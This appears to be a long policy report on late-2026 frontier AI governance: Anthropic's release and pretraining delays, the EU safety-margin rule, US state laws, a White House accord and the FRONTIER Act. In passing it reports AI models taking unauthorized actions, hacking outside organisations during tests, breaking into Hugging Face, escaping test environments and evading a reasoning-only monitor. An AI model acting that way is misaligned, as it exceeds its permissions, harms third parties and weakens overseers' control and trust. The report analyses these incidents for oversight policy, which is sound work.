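| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, pushing back some launches | Better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it for a time | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Enough progress on alignment and on protecting the weights |
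| Use of new models in research to improve later ones | Promised to try a waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Delaying it still lets Anthropic refine models that are already pretrained, for example with reinforcement learning.

The sentence announcing the release pause names no model and gives no start date. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began later or covers other models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers can still use the current models. Because the pause is on "general" releases, Anthropic could still give selected customers early access. The limit on internal use may already be over, since Amodei described it in the past tense.

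### Conditions for resuming

Amodei made resuming releases conditional on improving the misuse classifiers, which Anthropic had found "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not quantify that standard, for example by giving the share of dangerous requests the classifiers must catch or how long they must withstand skilled attackers. He also did not name a capability threshold that the delayed models had reached. OpenAI, by contrast, had tied part of its August slowdown to evidence that Astra might be Critical.

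Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders who had searched for weaknesses between April and September. On 6 October, almost three months early, it declared that the system had met the goal of matching or beating them. Anthropic could therefore use the system to set a numerical threshold for how hard the filters must be to defeat before releases resume.

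The new system may have contributed to the pause, because a better search exposes more weaknesses. But the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, and the inadequate filters may have been in another field. Anthropic has also been extending its cyber safeguards, and its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes new restrictions on finding ways to break widely used cryptography.

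The test for pretraining is just as vague. Amodei said Anthropic could delay the run further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company will judge its own progress, and a reader can't tell what result would satisfy it.

Most of the announcement describes decisions that Anthropic had already made. The 14-day wait is a promise about future models, but Amodei calls it an experiment and says only that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps over time. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it. Much of the case for continuing depends on his forecast that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

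Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy page on 2 December, but the newest version listed there was still 3.4, from July. The policy therefore does not require any of the four delays, and Anthropic can end them without a policy amendment, which would need the board's approval. Holden Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down unilaterally because of such a policy. Anthropic's unilateral slowdown does not disprove that prediction, because the policy did not require the slowdown.

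### How conservative the delays are

The release pause is an ordinary precaution. Anthropic found a weakness in its safeguards and held back the models that would depend on them. The pretraining delay is more conservative because Anthropic acted before there was a model to test.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay. In this it differs from the company's earlier pause, which Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

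Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. His November measures are based on the assumption that the next models will be more capable and need better filters, alignment and security, but they include no public estimate of how much more capable the models will be.

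Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute was growing 35x a year, which implies a rise of roughly 1.5x in six weeks. If progress is twice as fast, or about 1,200x a year, the rise is 2.3x. Both are far smaller than the sixfold buffer of 2023. Even these figures overstate the delay, because they assume that all progress stops for six weeks, while Anthropic's research continues.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities, using a model of AI development from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The median estimate is only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Researchers can keep finding better methods while they wait, so the January run may start from a stronger position than a November run would have.

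The waiting period has a larger effect in the model because it applies to each successive generation of AI systems. Each new system is available later to help develop the next, so the delays add up.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

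These are Lifland's median estimates and are very uncertain. They assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every incremental improvement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, instead estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with him isn't independent confirmation. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

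Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A 37-day delay is about a tenth of a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because he was describing what the whole industry might gain from pacing, not what Anthropic could gain alone. But it suggests that even the law he proposes would fall well short of his target unless a regulator lengthened the wait, which his proposal would allow.

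The delay is meant partly to slow the field, but mainly to give Anthropic time to prepare. Training pauses in the company's old policy had the same main purpose, though it has not restored that rule. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how much security and alignment work remains, and the staffing changes may matter more than the date. Amodei said Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

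### Pausing release and pausing development

Holding back a release limits misuse by the public but gives little protection against theft, because the weights are on Anthropic's servers whether or not customers can use the model. It also does nothing about what the model might do inside the company.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. A release pause therefore leaves the larger source of that risk in place.

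The pause can also widen the gap between the models Anthropic's staff use and those available to everyone else. Suppose the classifiers take ten weeks to fix after a new model finishes training. Under the 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers could start using the model to build its successor after two weeks, eight weeks before the public got access. During those eight weeks, customers couldn't use the model to find flaws in their own software, and most independent researchers couldn't study it. Anyone judging AI progress from public models would underestimate it. Such a gap already existed in August, when Anthropic kept its most capable model for internal use.

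Amodei's essay partly addresses this problem. Anthropic limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, and the 14-day wait restricts what staff can do with later ones. Johnson reports that the company has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could notice dangers in a model that the public has never used. How much the public learns will depend on what they are allowed to publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

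The wait has two weaknesses. It covers only research aimed at making later models more capable, so staff could use a new model for other work from the first day. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and a company that releases improvements to its staff in many small steps could argue that no single step is large enough to trigger the wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed a stricter version on 11 November. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. It could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The filing gives outsiders a start date they can check. Small steps would count together, because the rule compares each version with the last one to complete its wait.

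The proposal would not stop a developer from training the next version in the meantime. annawang argued that a ban on this would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and that better algorithms would accumulate while training was paused. The second argument also applies to Anthropic's pretraining delay. But that delay has an advantage that the other three lack, because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to train. This protection covers only the next generation and, for now, lasts only until January.

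### Amodei's case against a full stop

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wants to slow down through the most dangerous period while continuing to build.

This depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads responsible practices from one company to others. For example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. By this reasoning, a delay at Anthropic can reduce risk elsewhere if rivals copy it.

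Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and considers its safety standards far too low to justify this. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from second place. If so, Anthropic could delay for longer than it has chosen to, since losing the lead would weaken its influence without ending it.

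Lifland disagrees about how much time safety requires. Lifland doubts that developers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Neither side can settle the question with a test result. Six weeks and a hundred extra staff could make a real difference if alignment is mostly careful engineering, but would change very little if it needs discoveries that nobody has made yet.

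Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than the company's own measures. They would require

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company
- the wait of 60 to 90 days
- a way to control the pace of the frontier, preferably by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety

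Amodei prefers the last approach over limiting the computing power used for AI research, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Yet the release pause, his most prominent example of restraint, has no published threshold. Publishing the classifier standard and the abilities that make it necessary would show how such a law might work.

### Responses

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports. A Reuters story relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the early gain at about 8%, to $98.85, after the price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. These gains are slight evidence against Karnofsky's worry that a company that paused would help its rivals raise money. But one morning's trading can't show whether investors approved of the caution, expected it to cost very little or were reacting to something else. Rumours had spread over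 the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown.

The announcement also followed weeks of criticism from people concerned about AI safety. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

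Some LessWrong readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers as evidence of a real sacrifice. The embedded evaluators could answer the question better by comparing Anthropic's training plans from before the decision with what it did afterwards.

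Rival developers had responded to Amodei's first essay more than to the second. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both welcomed the September proposals. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. Support for a slower industry doesn't commit either company to a delay of its own. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival that ignored Anthropic's example could gain much of that distance in six weeks.

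In September, Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the executive calling for a slower pace ran the leading company. The November measures don't answer that objection, because Anthropic set every condition and will decide when it has met them. Amodei accepts that companies shouldn't have this power alone, and he suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. His timing may help, since Democrats had just won a House majority and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. The new Congress takes its seats in January, when Anthropic plans to start the delayed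 training run.

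## The European Union's requirement for a safety margin

The European Union's rule on safety margins comes from outside the companies, whereas Anthropic set the terms of its November delays itself and can end them when it chooses. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must allow for a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They choose the size of the margin but must explain it to a regulator.

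The safety margin requirement is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dated 10 July 2025. The European Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The chapter follows that paper in relying mainly on capability.

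### The Code and the AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't mention safety margins. A developer that hasn't signed the Code can therefore try to satisfy Article 55 in some other way. Signing doesn't prove compliance either, because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, thought a margin too small, it would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce risk as the Act requires.

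Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* also lists Microsoft and notes that Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

Signatories must write a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds. Developers must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's present level. A developer therefore always has a next threshold, whereas Anthropic's early policies left the higher safety levels undefined. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other risks, developers may use different criteria if tiers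 aren't suitable.

In its framework, the developer must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts shared with other companies, but the developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic's 2024 policy called only for an informal forecast of test scores by staff. A dated estimate is more useful to a regulator, which can later compare it with what happened.

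Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or a signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

As written, the requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026, and it makes no exception for developers whose rivals are careless. It is weaker in practice because each signatory decides what counts as acceptable. Rivals can still influence the result, because developers may consider competitors' models when they analyse a risk, and the Code waives its security requirements for any model less capable than one the public can already download.

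### What the margin must cover

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as incomplete elicitation or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- safeguards that work less well than expected, because someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them

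Most margins that companies have described measure only capability, so the third item goes beyond them. It matters because safeguards sometimes fail, as testers found with early versions of ChatGPT agent.

The reference to past accuracy is also unusual. A developer that had left basic techniques out of its tests, as Anthropic found it had in 2024, would have to allow for doing so again. Past overestimates of risk could instead justify a smaller margin. Most experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, and a developer could cite that result when assessing a similar risk.

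The list omits the time needed to install safeguards. The duty to act when risks will "soon" become unacceptable partly covers this, since a developer that waits until the last moment may have nothing ready. But the Code doesn't define "soon", and a developer needs much earlier warning for a safeguard that takes a year to build than for one that takes a week.

### A model just below a tier

An invented example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a developer sets a cyberattack tier at solving 50 out of 100 expert-level hacking tasks, and its new model solves 44. The developer must add allowances for uncertainty before comparing the model with the tier. A cautious company and an optimistic one might add them as follows.

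| Invented example, in tasks solved | Cautious developer | Optimistic developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 44 | 44 |
| Test error | +10 | +1 |
| Ability missed in elicitation | +6 | +1 |
| Growth over the next six months | +9 | +3 |
| Score to compare with the tier at 50 | 69 | 49 |

The cautious developer treats the model as having reached the tier and installs the required safeguards before release, while the optimistic one releases the model with its existing safeguards. Both developers must also consider whether their safeguards might fail. The cautious developer might assume that attackers will get past its filters for several weeks before anyone notices, but the optimistic one assumes it will find and fix any weakness within days.

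Either developer would have to document its reasoning. In its framework, it would justify placing the tier at 50, outline the safeguards required there and estimate when its models will pass it. From a measured score of 44, the cautious developer's growth rate of 1.5 tasks a month gives four months, and the optimistic developer's rate of 0.5 gives a year. Before release, it would also send the AI Office a Model Report containing

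- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- foreseeable conditions that would undermine the justification, such as a new tool that makes the model a better hacker
- the test results, the elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its successors may differ
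- how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

The AI Office could challenge the optimistic developer's allowance of one task for test error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, a score of 44 has a standard error of about five. Raising the allowance from one to five would bring the total to 53, above the tier. The developer might reply that it had repeated the test many times and always scored within one task of 44, but that shows only that the model performs consistently on those 100 tasks.

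The other two allowances are harder to challenge, because there is no formula for how much ability testers missed, and the developer knows more than the regulator about how fast its models will improve. The Code sets no minimum for either allowance and no method for combining them. The optimistic developer could also have avoided the problem by placing the tier at 60.

### How signatories state their margins

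OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly as a public summary of the framework the Code requires. The document describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier is the same as the Critical threshold that Astra reached that summer. To match legal definitions, OpenAI counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage as severe harm, a much lower bar than in its main *Preparedness Framework*.

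OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It doesn't quantify these margins, but gives the example that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, though it doesn't publish them. These practices address errors in assessment better than the other two uncertainties. OpenAI considers whether its safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't explain how much it allows for their failure, and the public summary contains no estimate of when its models will reach the next tier.

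OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks developers can address better by monitoring models after release. The Code doesn't allow this, because manipulation is one of the four risks that must have measurable tiers. Some of the tiers OpenAI does describe are also hard to measure. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of tests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded a monitor that was given only its reasoning, but not one that was also given its actions. It is unclear from OpenAI's description which tier that result would put Astra in.

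xAI (2026) published a framework a month after OpenAI's that refers to a "margin of security". It also repeats, word for word, OpenAI's sentence about reviewing the risk tiers and incorporating appropriate safety margins, although it doesn't define any tiers. xAI had previously been more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records two limits in xAI's 2025 framework: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. Neither was tied to a particular scenario of harm, but outsiders could at least discuss the numbers. The 2026 framework has neither.

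Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has a clearer warning system. Microsoft tests models on general abilities that tend to precede dangerous ones, such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering. It runs these tests during and after pretraining, after later training, before release, and at least every six months. If a model has frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates each dangerous capability from low to critical. Microsoft tests the model again after adding safeguards and will pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk sufficiently.

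| | Risk tiers | How the company allows for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | Unspecified margins; treats a tier as reached if it can't rule this out |
| xAI | Mentioned but not defined | Unspecified margins |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from low to critical | Early-warning tests at fixed stages; another assessment after adding safeguards |

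The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, so it may know much more than the public about the tiers, forecasts and margins.

### The AI Office's powers

The Code's first year was a grace period. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing a request for information is punishable in itself and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

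The prospect of these powers may already have had an effect. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was under pressure to give European institutions access to Claude Mythos. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the AI Office would ensure that it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Stan reports an agreement on access in June.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had not asked every developer because it was already in close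 dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The break-ins of that summer were a harder case. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests, Fortune (2026) reported. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). By October the EU was investigating both companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts that the Act covers models that escape from a test.

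The doubts are reasonable because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Code goes further. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but they need to complete the full assessment only before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's framework applies to the company's released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The EU may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part in the attack.

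As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not seem to have fined any model developer. It has limited staff for disputes of this kind. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the office's safety unit at just over 40 people, though in July the EU announced another team of 38 to police AI companies. To check a safety margin properly, staff would have to examine how the developer elicited its model's abilities, and possibly repeat the tests, for every major release.

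### Two objections to the rule

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The safety margin is a fair example of both complaints. The Act doesn't mention it, and developers can't know in advance whether the AI Office will consider their margin appropriate, even though a wrong guess could contribute to a large fine. Developers must also do a lot of paperwork, even for a model that turns out to be well below every tier.

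The burden is smaller for companies that already do most of this work. Anthropic said the Code's frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund found that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information as the Code's reports. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports, and METR (2025) released a free template based largely on the Code, with a section for estimated timelines. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, but a fixed number probably wouldn't resolve it. Anthropic abandoned its own sixfold buffer because it couldn't measure it, and a number in the Code would have been just as hard to measure across many companies and tests.

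Critics on the other side object that developers still choose their own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide how much risk to accept, but considers it critical that they must decide in advance and can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because companies can revise their frameworks, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it redefined its critical level for weapons. Under the Code, a company that made such a change would have to explain it in a log and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, but it wouldn't need approval.

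Signing has also not guaranteed that a company will publish a framework. Mistral still had not published one when it came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer ratings, although it may have given one to the AI Office confidentially.

The second objection is stronger, because the vagueness mostly favours developers until the AI Office challenges a margin. The Code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", which should let the AI Office hold every company to the best existing practice, but that practice is still weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' risk management between 8% and 34% in December 2025, and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score only 54%. The AI Office could raise the standard without prescribing a number by asking each developer how much margin it allows for each uncertainty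 and publishing the range of answers.

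## American laws and agreements on company thresholds

American developers write their own capability thresholds, and the state laws passed so far mainly require them to publish those thresholds and keep to them. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the EU code, neither law requires a safety margin. Six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, and Congress has been considering bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model.

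### The California and New York laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Each developer decides which abilities or test results count as warnings of such harm. Earlier proposals had included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law requires neither.

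New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must have a framework.

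| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules |
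| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeat violations |

Published summaries of New York's penalties differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which covers the later amendments, gives $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that needs a framework, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

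New York's regulator may matter more than the state's penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The regulator could use them to ask companies for more detail about their thresholds than California does.

California also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who handle these risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

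The duty to report incidents is narrow. In California, companies must report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. State attorneys general can still investigate such events under their ordinary powers, as Alabama's did after the break-in.

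### Complying with a threshold that is too high

These laws do little to constrain where a developer sets its threshold. Suppose most experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, but a developer sets its threshold at 80 and explains the choice in its framework. Its new model solves 75. The developer publishes the result and releases the model without extra safeguards, which complies with the law because the developer has followed its own framework.

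The next model solves 84. On 3 September, the developer raises the threshold to 90, and two days later it releases the model. California gives the developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might not see either until 3 October. The developer could justify the change by saying that the old test no longer distinguishes one strong model from another, and this might be true.

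The attorney general could argue that on 5 September the developer still had to follow the published version of its framework. The developer could avoid that argument by publishing the change before the release. The attorney general could also sue over a false or misleading justification, but not on the ground that 80 or 90 was too high.

Anthropic made a large change of this kind two months after SB 53 took effect, when it dropped its promise to pause. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that the company had praised the law in December 2025 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic gave up its promise openly and explained why at length, which is what a disclosure law can achieve, but the law did not keep the promise in place.

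The law may not have covered that promise anyway, because Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law may also not cover OpenAI's promise to stop development at its Critical threshold, which critics say is missing from the document OpenAI wrote partly for California. If only the compliance documents count as frameworks under SB 53, companies can keep their strictest promises in documents that California can't enforce.

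### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

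The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls |
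| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

An outside auditor would go beyond SB 53, which doesn't require one. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and it would write those standards itself. None of the five commitments mentions a capability threshold. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

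### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

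The bill leaves thresholds to developers but lets outsiders question them. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a framework would describe the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", and a company that changed its framework materially would have 30 days to publish a justification, as in California. The bill would add

- minimum federal requirements for frameworks, written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security
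- a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer had followed its framework
- an assessment at least every six months, by a licensed verification organisation, of whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough

The last of these would change the most, because a verifier could object to the hypothetical developer's threshold of 80. An auditor checking only compliance would have to pass that developer.

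Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a loose standard for rare disasters. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass, even if most of the benefits went to the developer and its customers while other people bore the risk. The bill also sets no allowance for error in either estimate, so a small mistake about the probability could reverse the result. If the chance were actually 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion, which exceeds the benefits.

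A verifier could recommend corrections, and the developer would have two weeks to describe its response. But the bill doesn't clearly penalise a developer that rejects the advice, as long as it files its reports and doesn't misrepresent anything. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10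 million per violation per day.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, welcomes this power but finds gaps around it. Only about five companies would have a verifier with a duty to warn of danger. The new office would have no dedicated funding, and the bill drops the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. The commentary also objects that the office would have no power to investigate. This objection is fair for smaller developers but slightly too strong for very large ones, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time and see the unredacted results.

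The bill's incident rules are stricter than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone. The Canary Institute interprets this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment, though it wants the bill to define "loss of control."

The bill's timetable is slow compared with AI progress. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence followed that July, they might not need one until July 2028. At Anthropic's 2024 estimate of 35x growth a year, effective compute would rise about 200-fold in the 18 months after enactment.

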